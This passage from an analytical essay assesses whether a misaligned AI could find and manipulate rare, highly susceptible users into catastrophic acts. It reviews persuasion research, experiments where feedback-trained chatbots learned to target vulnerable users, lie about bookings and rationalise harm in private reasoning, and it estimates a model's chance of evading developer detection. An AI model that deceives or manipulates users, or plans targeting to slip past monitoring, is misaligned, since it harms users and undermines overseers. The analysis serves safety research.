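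OpenAI's figures give the share of users affected in a single week, which was 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania. The yearly share would also be 0.07% if the same people showed these signs every week, and about 3.6% if different people did each week. Conditions of this kind often last for months, so the yearly share is probably well below 3.6%. A developer that can link conversations to accounts could narrow this range.

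A count of people also gives little indication of how much harm they suffered or caused. The actions in the study by Sharma and colleagues ranged from cancelling a subscription to ending a relationship, and some users lost money or got into legal trouble. Twelve thousand people each cancelling a subscription because of a false belief would be a serious failure for the developer, but one technician releasing a pathogen could start an epidemic. For a catastrophe, the relevant *p* is therefore the chance that someone is in a position to cause it and responds with an act that could do so. That chance must be lower than the chance of any strong response, and neither OpenAI's data nor Anthropic's measure it.

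## Who is extremely susceptible to influence

If a few users respond to a chatbot far more strongly than everyone else, something about them or their situation should explain it. Psychologists have looked for explanations in persuasion experiments, in studies of fraud victims, and more recently in the chat logs and medical records of people who came to harm while using chatbots.

### The same people every time, or different ones

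A stranger tells a sad story to a hundred passers-by, and three give him 20 euros. Those three may give money to anyone who asks. The story may have suited them, perhaps because each has a doctor in the family. Or he may have caught them when they were distracted or in a generous mood.

The difference would show if another stranger tried a different story a month later. If susceptibility is a stable trait, the same three people would pay again. If it depends on the match between person and message, or on the moment, most of the people who paid would not have paid the first time.

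Premise 1 of the objection, that attempts at influence have very large effects on a few people, could hold in any of these ways. A stable trait would be the easiest for developers to handle, because researchers could measure it with a questionnaire and recruit people with high scores. If susceptibility depends mostly on the match between the person and the approach, testing one approach reveals only a small part of the problem. Suppose each of 50 approaches works on one person in 100,000, and always on different people. One person in 2,000 is then susceptible to at least one of them, but an experiment with a single approach would find a rate 50 times lower, however many people took part.

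*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes research by Britain's AI Security Institute on nearly 100,000 people. According to Gausen, influence depends on the user, the length of the conversation, and the setting. This is consistent with all three explanations. The small gains from political microtargeting suggest that matching the message to the person matters little for short political messages, but a long private conversation gives a chatbot much more to match.

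### Understanding a message and yielding to it

The social psychologist William McGuire proposed an influential account of persuadability in 1968. He argued that a message changes someone's mind only if the person takes it in and then yields to it. In its simplest form:

chance of influence = chance of taking the message in × chance of yielding to it

Some traits make people more likely to follow an argument but less likely to accept it, or the reverse. Intelligent listeners follow a complicated argument more easily but are also quicker to notice its flaws. People with very low self-esteem may be too withdrawn to follow the argument, while people with very high self-esteem follow it but see no reason to change their minds. People in the middle of the range can therefore be the most persuadable.

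The table shows this for three invented people with low, medium and high levels of such a trait. The last two columns assume that someone patiently explains the message until each person is much more likely to understand it.

| Position on the trait | Takes the message in | Yields | Influenced | Takes it in after patient explanation | Influenced after patient explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
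| Low | 10% | 90% | 9% | 55% | 50% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% | 38% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% | 95% | 10% |

In 1992, the psychologists Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood pooled the results of earlier experiments. People with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with high or low self-esteem, as McGuire's account predicts. Less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent people, with no peak at moderate intelligence. McGuire's account is consistent with this if most of the messages were simple enough for nearly everyone to understand, since only differences in yielding would matter.

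A chatbot can simplify an argument, repeat it and answer questions about it. If this helps nearly everyone take in the message, the most persuadable people should be those who yield most easily, no longer those in the middle, as in the last column of the table. One recent result fits this prediction. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants had to work through fluent, information-dense counterarguments to resist the AI. Persuasion was linked to need for cognition, the inclination to enjoy effortful thinking, and the paper suggests that participants with little of it were less willing to make that effort.

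In the same experiments, participants who rated themselves as more experienced in a field answered its questions more confidently and accurately, but they were no better at resisting persuasion in physics or logic. In probability they seemed slightly worse, although that could easily be chance after several comparisons. Self-rated experience is very different from a professional qualification, so the result is weak evidence about a virologist or a bank's head of security. But a developer cannot assume that expertise makes people hard to influence.

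McGuire's account is mildly reassuring on premise 1. In the table, the most persuadable person facing an ordinary message is about three times as likely to be influenced as the least persuadable, a much smaller difference than a heavy tail would produce. This holds only when one trait drives both understanding and yielding. A clever person who follows every argument may also yield easily for an unrelated reason, such as loneliness, and then a low chance of yielding no longer offsets the high chance of understanding.

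### What questionnaires predict

If extreme susceptibility is a stable trait, a questionnaire should be able to detect it. *I should have known better* (Teunisse, Case and colleagues, 2020) presents a 12-item gullibility scale that measures persuadability and insensitivity to signs that someone is untrustworthy. Gullibility was distinct from trust, so a person can trust others readily without being easy to fool. *The Gullible Person* (Teunisse, 2022) suggests that gullibility may be an enduring trait that makes people more likely to become scam victims.

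Teunisse and colleagues checked the scale by comparing scam victims with members of the Skeptics Society. Almost any scale would look good on groups this different, and most people resemble neither. Victims may also describe themselves as gullible because they recently lost money, in which case the fraud caused their high scores.

A later study, *Gotcha! Behavioural validation of the Gullibility Scale* (George, Teunisse and Case, 2020), avoided the second problem. In it, 219 psychology students completed the questionnaire and received fake phishing emails six weeks later. Those who clicked on the link had significantly higher gullibility scores than those who did not. This is the best evidence here that the trait exists, because the study measured real behaviour after the questionnaire. However, the difference in average scores doesn't show how many of the high scorers clicked, and clicking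 on a link is a much smaller step than sending one's savings to a stranger.

Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, studied a far larger group with a longer questionnaire, the 54-item StP-II, which covers ten characteristics, including self-control, sensation seeking and sensitivity to social pressure. The 6,609 respondents had volunteered through a BBC website, and about three quarters had a university degree. They reported which of ten kinds of fraud they had encountered in the past three years, how believable each had seemed, whether they had replied and whether they had lost anything. Of the respondents, 42% had replied to a fraud and 22% had lost something to at least one.

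The questionnaire predicted these answers poorly. Its overall score had a correlation of only 0.25 with how believable people found the frauds. Sensitivity to social pressure had the strongest link. For a person with an average chance of finding at least one of the frauds believable (about 18%), one extra point on that seven-point scale would raise the chance to about 24%.

Modic and colleagues also report Nagelkerke's R², which measures, from 0 to 1, how much a statistical model improves on guesswork. It was 0.10 for believing a fraud, 0.07 for replying and 0.31 for losing something. But the model for losses also included whether the person had replied to a fraudster, which multiplied the odds of a loss by about 12. Fraudsters seldom get anything from people who ignore them, so most of the loss model's predictive power comes from how fraud works rather than from the victim's personality.

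The type of fraud mattered too. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents gave an average of 2.56 to an advertisement for a suspiciously cheap flat and 1.18 to an email announcing a lottery win, so at most 3% can have rated the lottery email 7. Almost everyone dismisses such emails, but sending them is presumably still profitable because a few people respond.

Before calculating the correlations, Modic and colleagues removed 660 responses, a tenth of the sample, because they lay more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. Believability averaged 1.74 and could not go below 1, so no one could be removed for being too sceptical, and the people removed were almost certainly those who had found the frauds most believable. Removing outliers is common practice and makes averages more stable, but here it limits what the correlations can show about the most credulous people.

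StP-II was no better at predicting persuasion by an AI. In the three experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that used the scale, it was only weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion, so the people who would believe an implausible email are evidently not always the ones a fluent chatbot persuades.

### Lapses of judgement

Research on fraud victims suggests a reason why personality predicts so little. In earlier studies reviewed by Modic and colleagues, falling for a fraud resembles an error of judgement that depends on influences that briefly suspend careful thinking, and it is not directly linked to intelligence. Low self-control makes people more vulnerable, whether it is a lasting trait or a passing state. Agreeable people, introverts and people who tend not to think ahead also seem somewhat more vulnerable.

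Fraud also proceeds in steps, and different characteristics matter at each one. The victim first finds the offer plausible, then replies and finally loses something. In the survey, nine of the ten characteristics were related to believing a fraud, five to replying and three to losing something. Once people had replied, their personality mattered much less than the reply itself. One explanation Modic and colleagues mention is the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue because one has already invested time or money.

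Another account of fraud ends with the fraudster returning to the same victim. Repeated losses could reflect a stable trait, but they could equally result from the first loss, since a person who has paid once has a reason to believe that the next payment will recover the money. For premise 1, this means that an unremarkable person can become a strong responder during an exchange, and a questionnaire given beforehand would not have identified them.

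### Illness, isolation and prolonged use

The best-documented cases in which chatbots seem to affect people strongly involve severe mental illness. Researchers in Denmark searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients (Healthcare in Europe) for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the most common harms were delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. The study also found signs that chatbots may have worsened mania.

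The sample is less selective than most collections of such cases because these patients did not come forward to report that a chatbot had harmed them. But 38 in 54,000, or about one in 1,400, is not the rate of harm among psychiatric patients. Many of them may never have used a chatbot, and clinicians write about chatbots only if the subject comes up. The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?* reports just over 180 mentions of chatbots in the notes. The notes also cannot show whether a patient's delusions would have worsened anyway. The researchers singled out intensive, prolonged use, but a patient who is becoming manic may also start using a chatbot much more.

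*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers far fewer people in much greater detail. Its 19 users exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots, some of them tens of thousands within months. They came from a survey about harm or a support group, and the researchers excluded logs that did not appear to show delusions. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show that long use leads to delusions. It cites earlier psychological work in which mild delusional experiences, which occur in the general population, became clinically serious when something like social isolation reinforced them. Extreme chatbot use may cause isolation or result from it.

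A randomised trial described by Gausen gives better evidence that long use can change people. In the trial, 3,500 people used AI systems for a month, and the researchers varied how strongly each system sought a relationship with the user and how much contact people had with it. Participants came to seek the AI's company more while enjoying it less, and they became most attached to systems that were moderately relationship-seeking. Emotional conversations lifted their mood briefly but brought no lasting benefit. This suggests that some dependence can develop in ordinary volunteers within weeks, although being attached to a system is not the same as doing what it asks.

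Other circumstances are plausible causes of susceptibility, but there is much less evidence for them. A recent widow may have nobody to ask for a second opinion, and a man deep in debt has more reason to believe in a quick way out. Dementia can weaken the ability to check a claim, and people who sleep badly may talk with a chatbot at night and think less carefully. These examples fit the finding that fraud exploits lapses of self-control. The study of the 19 chat logs had codes for isolation and mental-health diagnoses, but none for bereavement, debt, cognitive decline or lack of sleep, so it cannot show how often these played a part.

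### Susceptibility to a chatbot in particular

A person can be suspicious of salesmen, politicians and unexpected emails and still trust a chatbot completely. The questions on the gullibility scales are about dealings with other people, where the danger is a dishonest stranger. In the 19 chat logs, users came to see the chatbot as a companion or a conscious being. All of them treated it as sentient at some point, and at least 15 expressed romantic interest in it.

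In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to reciprocate and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after a romantic message from either side. These figures are associations within a small group of badly affected users. They also rely on annotations by a language model, which agreed with the majority of human annotators in about 78% of the cases checked.

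Agreement was the other constant feature. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. Around half of the logs contained invented scientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. The chatbots had a strong effect on these people by agreeing with them. The people were not gullible in the ordinary sense. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence, so a person with a delusion is very hard to persuade of anything that contradicts it.

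As in the Claude conversations, agreeing with users is different from steering them towards a goal of the model's own, but a few episodes in the logs come closer to steering. One user wanted to kill staff at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to. This changed the order of his plan, but he already wanted to kill. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases according to the paper's summary, although one passage gives 17%.

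Another pattern in the logs is more relevant to misalignment. Some users feared that the company would erase "their" chatbot, and devised rituals and coded messages to carry its personality over into new conversations. One asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the developer's safeguards, then pasted it into conversation after conversation. He was working against a safeguard for what he saw as the chatbot's sake. This took little effort and may have achieved nothing, but a person who believes a chatbot is conscious and in danger has a motive that a gullibility questionnaire would not measure.

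Most of these conversations took place with GPT-4o, an older model. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested whether newer models behave differently. It built 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, then compared current models' responses with the original replies. The newer models still showed behaviours typical of such spirals. Because the test starts from conversations that had already gone wrong, it cannot show how often a newer model would lead a user into a delusional spiral. It also does not measure how users would have reacted to the new responses.

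Trust in a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to its influence. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and its attention to the user's context, and measured how much people's confidence in experts changed. Frequent AI users trusted the chatbot more, both emotionally and as a competent source. People who knew more about AI trusted its competence less, but the experiment found no link between their knowledge and how far the chatbot persuaded them. Knowledge of AI may therefore make people warier without making them harder to influence. A chatbot that was both warm and attentive to context was no more persuasive than one that was neither.

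### Why a good predictor still flags mostly the wrong people

Even a much better questionnaire would still struggle to pick out people as rare as those in premise 1. Suppose a developer has a million users and worries about the 100 most susceptible. It pays special attention to the 10,000 users with the highest questionnaire scores. The table shows how many of the 100 would be among those 10,000 if both susceptibility and scores followed bell curves.

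| Correlation between score and susceptibility | Of the 100 most susceptible, number among the 10,000 flagged | Share of flagged users who are not among the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 8 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | about 35 | 99.7% |
| 0.7 | about 75 | 99.3% |

StP-II scores had a correlation of 0.25 with believing frauds. At that level, the questionnaire would find eight times as many of the 100 most susceptible users as a random selection of 10,000 users would, but still miss more than nine in ten. Even with a correlation of 0.7, which would be remarkable for a personality scale, it would miss a quarter of them, and more than 99 of every 100 people it flagged would not be among the most susceptible.

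Psychiatry has the same difficulty, even with much richer data. The Danish group behind the chatbot study also trained an algorithm on the records of 24,449 psychiatric patients, using more than a thousand variables, to predict who would develop schizophrenia or bipolar disorder within five years. PsyPost reports that about 13 of every 100 patients flagged as high-risk later received one of these diagnoses, compared with about 5 of every 100 flagged as low-risk. A clinic can use this prediction to decide which patients to examine more closely. But these conditions are far more common among psychiatric patients than a one-in-a-million trait is among the general public.

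A developer therefore cannot easily use a questionnaire or profile to identify the most susceptible users in advance and protect them. It can add safeguards for a large flagged group, but then it treats many people as vulnerable who are not. Or it can protect everyone in the same way without knowing who is at risk, for example by making the model less sycophantic.

### How many people pass through a susceptible state

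If susceptibility depends on circumstances, the most susceptible users in January are partly different people from those in July. Let *P* be the share of users in an extremely susceptible state at any one time, and let the state last *d* months on average. If new people enter it at a steady rate and nobody enters it twice, the share who are in it at some point during a year is

*P* × (1 + 12/*d*)

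If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is in such a state at any time, that is 120,000 people. The total over a year is the same if the state is permanent. It rises to 600,000 if the state lasts three months, as the worst period after a loss might, and to about 1.6 million if it lasts one month.

These people need not be unusually gullible in the rest of their lives, and they may include someone who holds a responsible job and is normally hard to fool. Because users return regularly, they can be using a deployed assistant when they become susceptible. If the state lasts three months, an experiment that tests each volunteer once would find at most a fifth of those who would be extremely susceptible at some point that year.

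## How a model could single out the susceptible

A developer that tries to find its most susceptible users will mostly flag the wrong people, and a misaligned model trying to exploit them has the same difficulty. The model has only what users write to it, without questionnaires or medical records. Premise 3 of the objection therefore depends on whether the model can recognise susceptible people from their messages or, failing that, get them to reveal themselves by responding.

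### A chatbot trained to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to earn good ratings from their users. Companies have reason to train this way because thumbs-up ratings cost nothing to collect and satisfied users tend to come back. The users in the experiment were simulated. One language model wrote their life stories, and others played the users and rated the chatbot's answers.

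In each round of training, the chatbot answered a new batch of users, and the model playing each user rated the answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if the user had clicked thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They adjusted the chatbot to give more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones before the next round. The 128,000 opening situations came from four settings.

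| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels drawn to a harmful habit or act, such as gambling or violence | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
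| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

The chatbot learned to do this through training, without being told to. It started as Llama 3, whose safety training made it behave almost entirely properly, except in some of the advice conversations. But its answers varied a little each time. When a slightly more indulgent answer earned a better rating, training made such answers more common, and the next round started from there. Within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging theft, violence and drug use. One invented user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, asked whether she could take medicines from her pharmacy and sell them. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her she would only be borrowing.

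### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. That is especially unrealistic in therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users. The chatbot saw notes on each user's age, work, history and character, as if from earlier conversations. Vulnerable users, whose notes suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging their habits. The others, whose notes suggested that they made their own decisions, rewarded good advice.

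Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising the other 98% properly. Treating everyone the same way would have displeased one group or the other, so to earn the best ratings it had to tell them apart, which the notes made possible.

The researchers showed the difference with a single message from a man three days off methamphetamine who feared that exhaustion would cost him his job. They sent it to a chatbot trained with a user population that was 10% vulnerable. When the notes about him described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it told him to take a small dose. When the notes described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, it praised his three days and warned him against relapsing.

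Notes that describe someone as gullible make vulnerable users easy to recognize, so Williams and colleagues also tested less obvious clues, with half the users vulnerable. In one version, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to exploit the vulnerable users even faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility. Another version had no notes, and the two groups' opening messages differed only subtly. The chatbot had difficulty telling the users apart after one message but not after two. When the opening messages were identical, the chatbot could identify vulnerable users only by their reactions. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with the others.

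The colours show that the chatbot only had to find a sign that went with good ratings, without understanding gullibility. The version with identical openings is closer to premise 3, since real users aren't labelled, but the chatbot was much less precise in that version. With equal groups, 79% of the harmful conversations were with vulnerable users. If the same rates applied when 2% of users were vulnerable, that share would be 7%, and the rest would be with people who disliked the advice. As Williams and colleagues point out, the rates would probably change, because a chatbot that is unsure about a user gets less reward on average from harmful answers when few users reward them.

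The chatbot received a rating after every conversation, so it could learn from many successes with vulnerable users. But a model looking for someone to commit one disastrous act would have no earlier successes of that kind to learn from.

### What tests and safeguards missed

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user hints at a different answer. Even the chatbots trained only on users who rewarded bad answers often scored about the same as the original model, and the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users was indistinguishable from it.

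The same selectivity could make the results of persuasion experiments misleading. A model that tried to influence only a few selected participants would have an average effect close to zero, and a developer might wrongly conclude that it couldn't persuade people.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, and both worked poorly. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy but improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests. They also had another model review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. That helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and began talking users out of booking, which is harder to spot. The reviewing model could recognise open encouragement of a harmful habit but often missed slanted advice.

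The chatbot's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When the researchers had the chatbot think in a private scratchpad before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### What researchers have found since

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their set-up were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took up a harmful habit on the chatbot's advice had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The experiment shows that this kind of targeting can emerge from training, but not how often it would. The researchers found similar behaviour in versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters. However, both Gemma 2 and Llama 3 date from 2024, and developers now train models on much more than human ratings.

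Ratings still play a part, however, and real ones can favour harmful behaviour, as with the high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations with Claude. Developers often train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering answer.

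Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether 15 later models would exploit customers on a company's behalf. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each and recorded which option a model recommended without instructions to favour either. Then they told the model, in instructions hidden from the customer, to promote the other option. In one case, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Before the instruction, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. Afterwards, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

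The researchers paired every message that disclosed a weakness with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". This let them measure how much more often the hidden goal led a model to exploit a weakness than to use the corresponding strength. Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option, and 12 exploited distress or lack of money to do so. Across the nine models with freely available weights, the difference was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 points for lack of money.

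Other weaknesses made less difference. Across the same nine models, customers who said they did not understand the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they did, and having nobody to talk to had no effect. This is surprising, because one would expect a manipulator to look for ignorance and isolation.

Two models from OpenAI did not target weaknesses in this way. GPT-5.4-mini promoted the company's option in 31% of replies, but less often to users who lacked money than to users who had it. GPT-6.1 Sol promoted the option in at most 2% of replies. The newest Gemini model in the test had some of the largest effects, 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for lack of money. Newer models therefore differ, and developers can apparently train a capable model to avoid targeting users' weaknesses.

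The study supports only part of premise 3. The customers stated their weaknesses outright, and the company gave the models their goal instead of the models forming it themselves. Jiang and colleagues also did not measure whether customers would have followed the advice.

### Reading people from their messages

Outside such tests, few people announce their weaknesses in one sentence, so a model would have to infer them. In privacy research, *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that language models can infer location, age, income and sex from ordinary text, more accurately and on a larger scale than older methods. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that such inference takes a fraction of the time and money a human analyst would need, and that models can even infer private attributes from the advertisements a person sees online. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that clues add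 up over repeated conversations, so returning users often reveal more.

These abilities may be weaker in practice. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) cautions that many of the studies used clean text written to contain the attributes in question, whereas people's online activity is messy and often unrelated to those attributes. Age and income are also weak clues to susceptibility, and even questionnaires written to measure it predict it poorly.

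A chat assistant has better evidence, because people confide in it. Some users in the Claude conversations called the assistant "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for everyday decisions and said it knew better than they did. Others repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the replies word for word. A model could easily see that these people might do as it suggested. Sharma and colleagues also found that signs of vulnerability and similar risk factors were mostly associated with higher rates of both potential and actual disempowerment. However, one model rated both the risk factors and the disempowerment from the same transcript, so its impression of one may have affected its rating of the other.

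Knowing about a person could also help a model word its appeal, but the gains from this were small or absent in the political experiments described earlier. Jiang and colleagues cite two studies with more positive results. In one, GPT-4 argued more persuasively in debates when it had personal information about its opponent. In the other, personalised messages written by language models did better than generic ones. The objection depends very little on this mixed evidence, because a model that used the same words with everyone would still make fewer failed attempts if it knew whom to approach.

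### Letting the susceptible come forward

Copies of a deployed model could find susceptible users without knowing anything about them beforehand, by trying one approach on all their users and continuing only with those who responded. The stranger who told his taxi story to a hundred passers-by likewise knew nothing about the three who paid.

Scam emails already single out the susceptible. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why the emails are so implausible. On a website that collects them, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised money, and 34% named another West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with fraud, so a scammer who wanted as many replies as possible would do better to claim to be from Switzerland.

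Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained why a scammer would send an email that few people believe. Sending emails is almost free, but the scammer has to conduct a long correspondence by hand with everyone who replies. Someone who replies and later sees through the story takes up hours of the scammer's time and pays nothing. The scammer can't see who is gullible, so he tells a story that puts off nearly everyone else. A more believable email would bring more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but it would also bring so many doubters that his profit would fall.

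Suppose a share *d* of people would pay if the scammer corresponded with them, each for a net gain of *G*, and a correspondence with anyone else costs him *C*. Corresponding with everyone is profitable if *d* × *G* is greater than (1 − *d*) × *C*, which means that

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If one person in 100 would pay, a scammer can profit from corresponding with everyone only if each payer brings in more than 99 times the cost of a wasted correspondence. Otherwise he has to be selective, and selection works badly when payers are rare. In one of Herley's examples, a payer brings in nine times the cost of a wasted correspondence, and the scammer can tell a random payer from a random non-payer 90% of the time. If one person in ten would pay, his most profitable strategy reaches 82% of the payers. If one in 100 would, it reaches only 34%, so the number of victims falls about 24-fold although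 payers are only ten times rarer.

People should also be safer from scammers if different approaches work on different people. If the payers in the second case fell into 20 equally large groups, each needing a different approach, the most profitable strategy would reach only about 2% of them. The same variety would make susceptible people harder for experimenters to find.

### When conversations cost almost nothing

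Both protections depend on the cost of a wasted correspondence. Suppose one person in 10,000 would pay. If a wasted correspondence costs $20 of the scammer's time, corresponding with everyone is profitable only if each victim brings in about $200,000. If a chatbot can do it for a tenth of a cent, $10 per victim is enough. The scammer would no longer need to put anyone off and could send everyone his most believable story.

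Herley mentions this limiting case but does not pursue it, because he assumes that attacks cost something and yield a limited gain. If attacks cost nothing, or if the attacker places unlimited value on each success, the best strategy is to attack everyone. A misaligned model that needed one person for one catastrophic act would nearly meet both conditions.

Herley assumes that criminals on the internet run a negligible risk of arrest, so it hardly matters to them that most people recognise a scam email immediately. A developer, however, can withdraw a deployed model if it recognises what the model is doing. Each approach to the wrong user therefore risks exposing the model, and cheaper computing does not reduce that risk.

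### One susceptible person in 10,000

Suppose one user in 10,000 is susceptible, and a model recognises half of these users but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a million users, it would flag 50 of the 100 susceptible people and 9,999 others. About one flag in 200 would be correct.

If each wrong approach has a 1% chance of being noticed, the chance that 200 of them pass unnoticed is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The model might reach a susceptible person sooner, so its chance of reaching one before anybody notices is higher, about a third. In general, if there are *w* wrong approaches for each right one and each wrong one has a chance *q* of being noticed, the chance of reaching a susceptible person first is 1 / (1 + *w* × *q*). The table changes one assumption at a time.

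| Assumption changed | Wrong approaches for each right one | Chance of reaching a susceptible person before anyone notices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 33% |
| The model recognises every susceptible user | 100 | 50% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of other users | 20 | 83% |
| It wrongly flags 10% of other users | 2,000 | 5% |
| One user in 100 is susceptible | 2 | 98% |
| One user in a million is susceptible | 20,000 | 0.5% |
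| A wrong approach has a 0.1% chance of being noticed | 200 | 83% |
| A wrong approach has a 10% chance of being noticed | 200 | 5% |
| The model approaches everyone | 9,999 | 1% |

Recognizing a larger share of the susceptible users helps the model very little. The result depends mainly on how rare they are, how often the model mistakes other users for them, and how likely a wrong approach is to be noticed. A model that couldn't recognize them and approached everyone would have a one-in-three chance only if about one in 5,000 wrong approaches were noticed (last row).

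Nobody has measured any of these three quantities for a catastrophic act. Herley doubts that attackers can achieve a low rate of false flags when victims are rare, because an accurate detector might need hundreds of known victims to learn from, and an attacker would have to find them before he had the detector. A language model may depend less on its own victims, since it has learned about people from a vast amount of text, but nobody knows whether that is enough to recognise a trait found in one person in 10,000. Vulnerable users in the therapy experiment were 200 times as common, at 2% of users.

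Some of the other assumptions overstate the model's chances. The calculation assumes that the model always succeeds with a susceptible person, and that this person can do serious harm. If only a few susceptible people can, suitable targets are rarer and the model's chances are worse. The calculation also understates those chances by assuming that the developer stops the model as soon as anyone notices. In practice, a complaint takes time to reach someone who can act on it, and the model keeps talking to other users in the meantime.

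### Who would notice

Premise 6 depends on nobody noticing in time, and detecting an approach takes several steps. If one user in five finds an approach odd, one in ten of those users reports it, and the developer follows up half the reports, the chance of detection is the 1% assumed above. These figures are invented, but the developer could raise the chance by making reporting easier or following up more reports.

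Users influenced by a chatbot are poor witnesses to that influence. In an experiment described by Jiang and colleagues, advisers built on GPT-4o with a hidden objective raised participants' odds of choosing the inferior option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. Some of the Claude users who sent messages written by the assistant only later regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me". People whom a model approaches by mistake are better witnesses, because the approach did not work on them. But chatbots give strange answers for many innocent reasons, so even a sceptical user may see nothing worth reporting.

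Families and friends can notice changes that the user does not, and nearly half of the accounts of chatbot-related harm described earlier came from people who knew the user. But they may be unable to stop the harm. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin critiquing Herley's paper of the same title, argues that fraud victims often carry on despite warnings from friends, family and banks. A relative's warning may therefore do more good if it also reaches the developer.

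Journalists can make one family's experience public, but usually only after the harm has happened. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 BBC report about a chatbot that encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen, and a 2023 Vice report about a man who died by suicide after talking with a chatbot. They observe that the best-known cases happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This is consistent with their experiment, but a handful of cases cannot show that the training caused the harm.

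The provider can search every conversation, so it sees far more than anyone else. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to tell replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. The best detector was right about 83% of the time when given both the customer's message and the reply, compared with at most 62% for general-purpose models without this training. It missed more exploitative replies to vulnerable customers than to others, perhaps because a sympathetic reply also mentions the customer's troubles. It also did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from its training.

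Rarity also makes it harder for the provider to find manipulation. Suppose a model manipulates the user in one conversation in 100,000, and a detector catches 80% of these conversations but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. With 100 million conversations a day, the detector would flag 800 manipulative conversations and about a million innocent ones. Staff who read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged conversations a day would have a 55% chance of seeing at least one real case on the first day and a 98% chance within five days.

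Those odds are good because the staff need only one real case, but they would also have to recognise it as manipulation. By the earlier estimate from Claude conversations, tens of thousands of the same 100 million conversations could seriously distort the user's view of reality, mostly through ordinary flattery. A single manipulative conversation could easily look like one of these, and a developer might need to compare several manipulative conversations to see that they all pushed users in the same direction.

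## Which users have the leverage to matter

Even a model that found the most susceptible users without alerting anyone would gain little from most of them, because they lack the means to cause a catastrophe. Premise 4 of the objection is that some users have the means. The number who do depends on what kind of help the model would need and from how many people.

### Kinds of leverage

Money pays for equipment, staff, computing power and years of work without results. A treasurer who can release a company's funds has this kind of leverage even if she isn't rich herself. But money alone is enough only if everything else the user needs can be bought from sellers who don't ask what it is for. A billionaire who wanted to spread a disease or shut down a power grid would still have to hire people who knew how, and any of them could refuse or go to the police.

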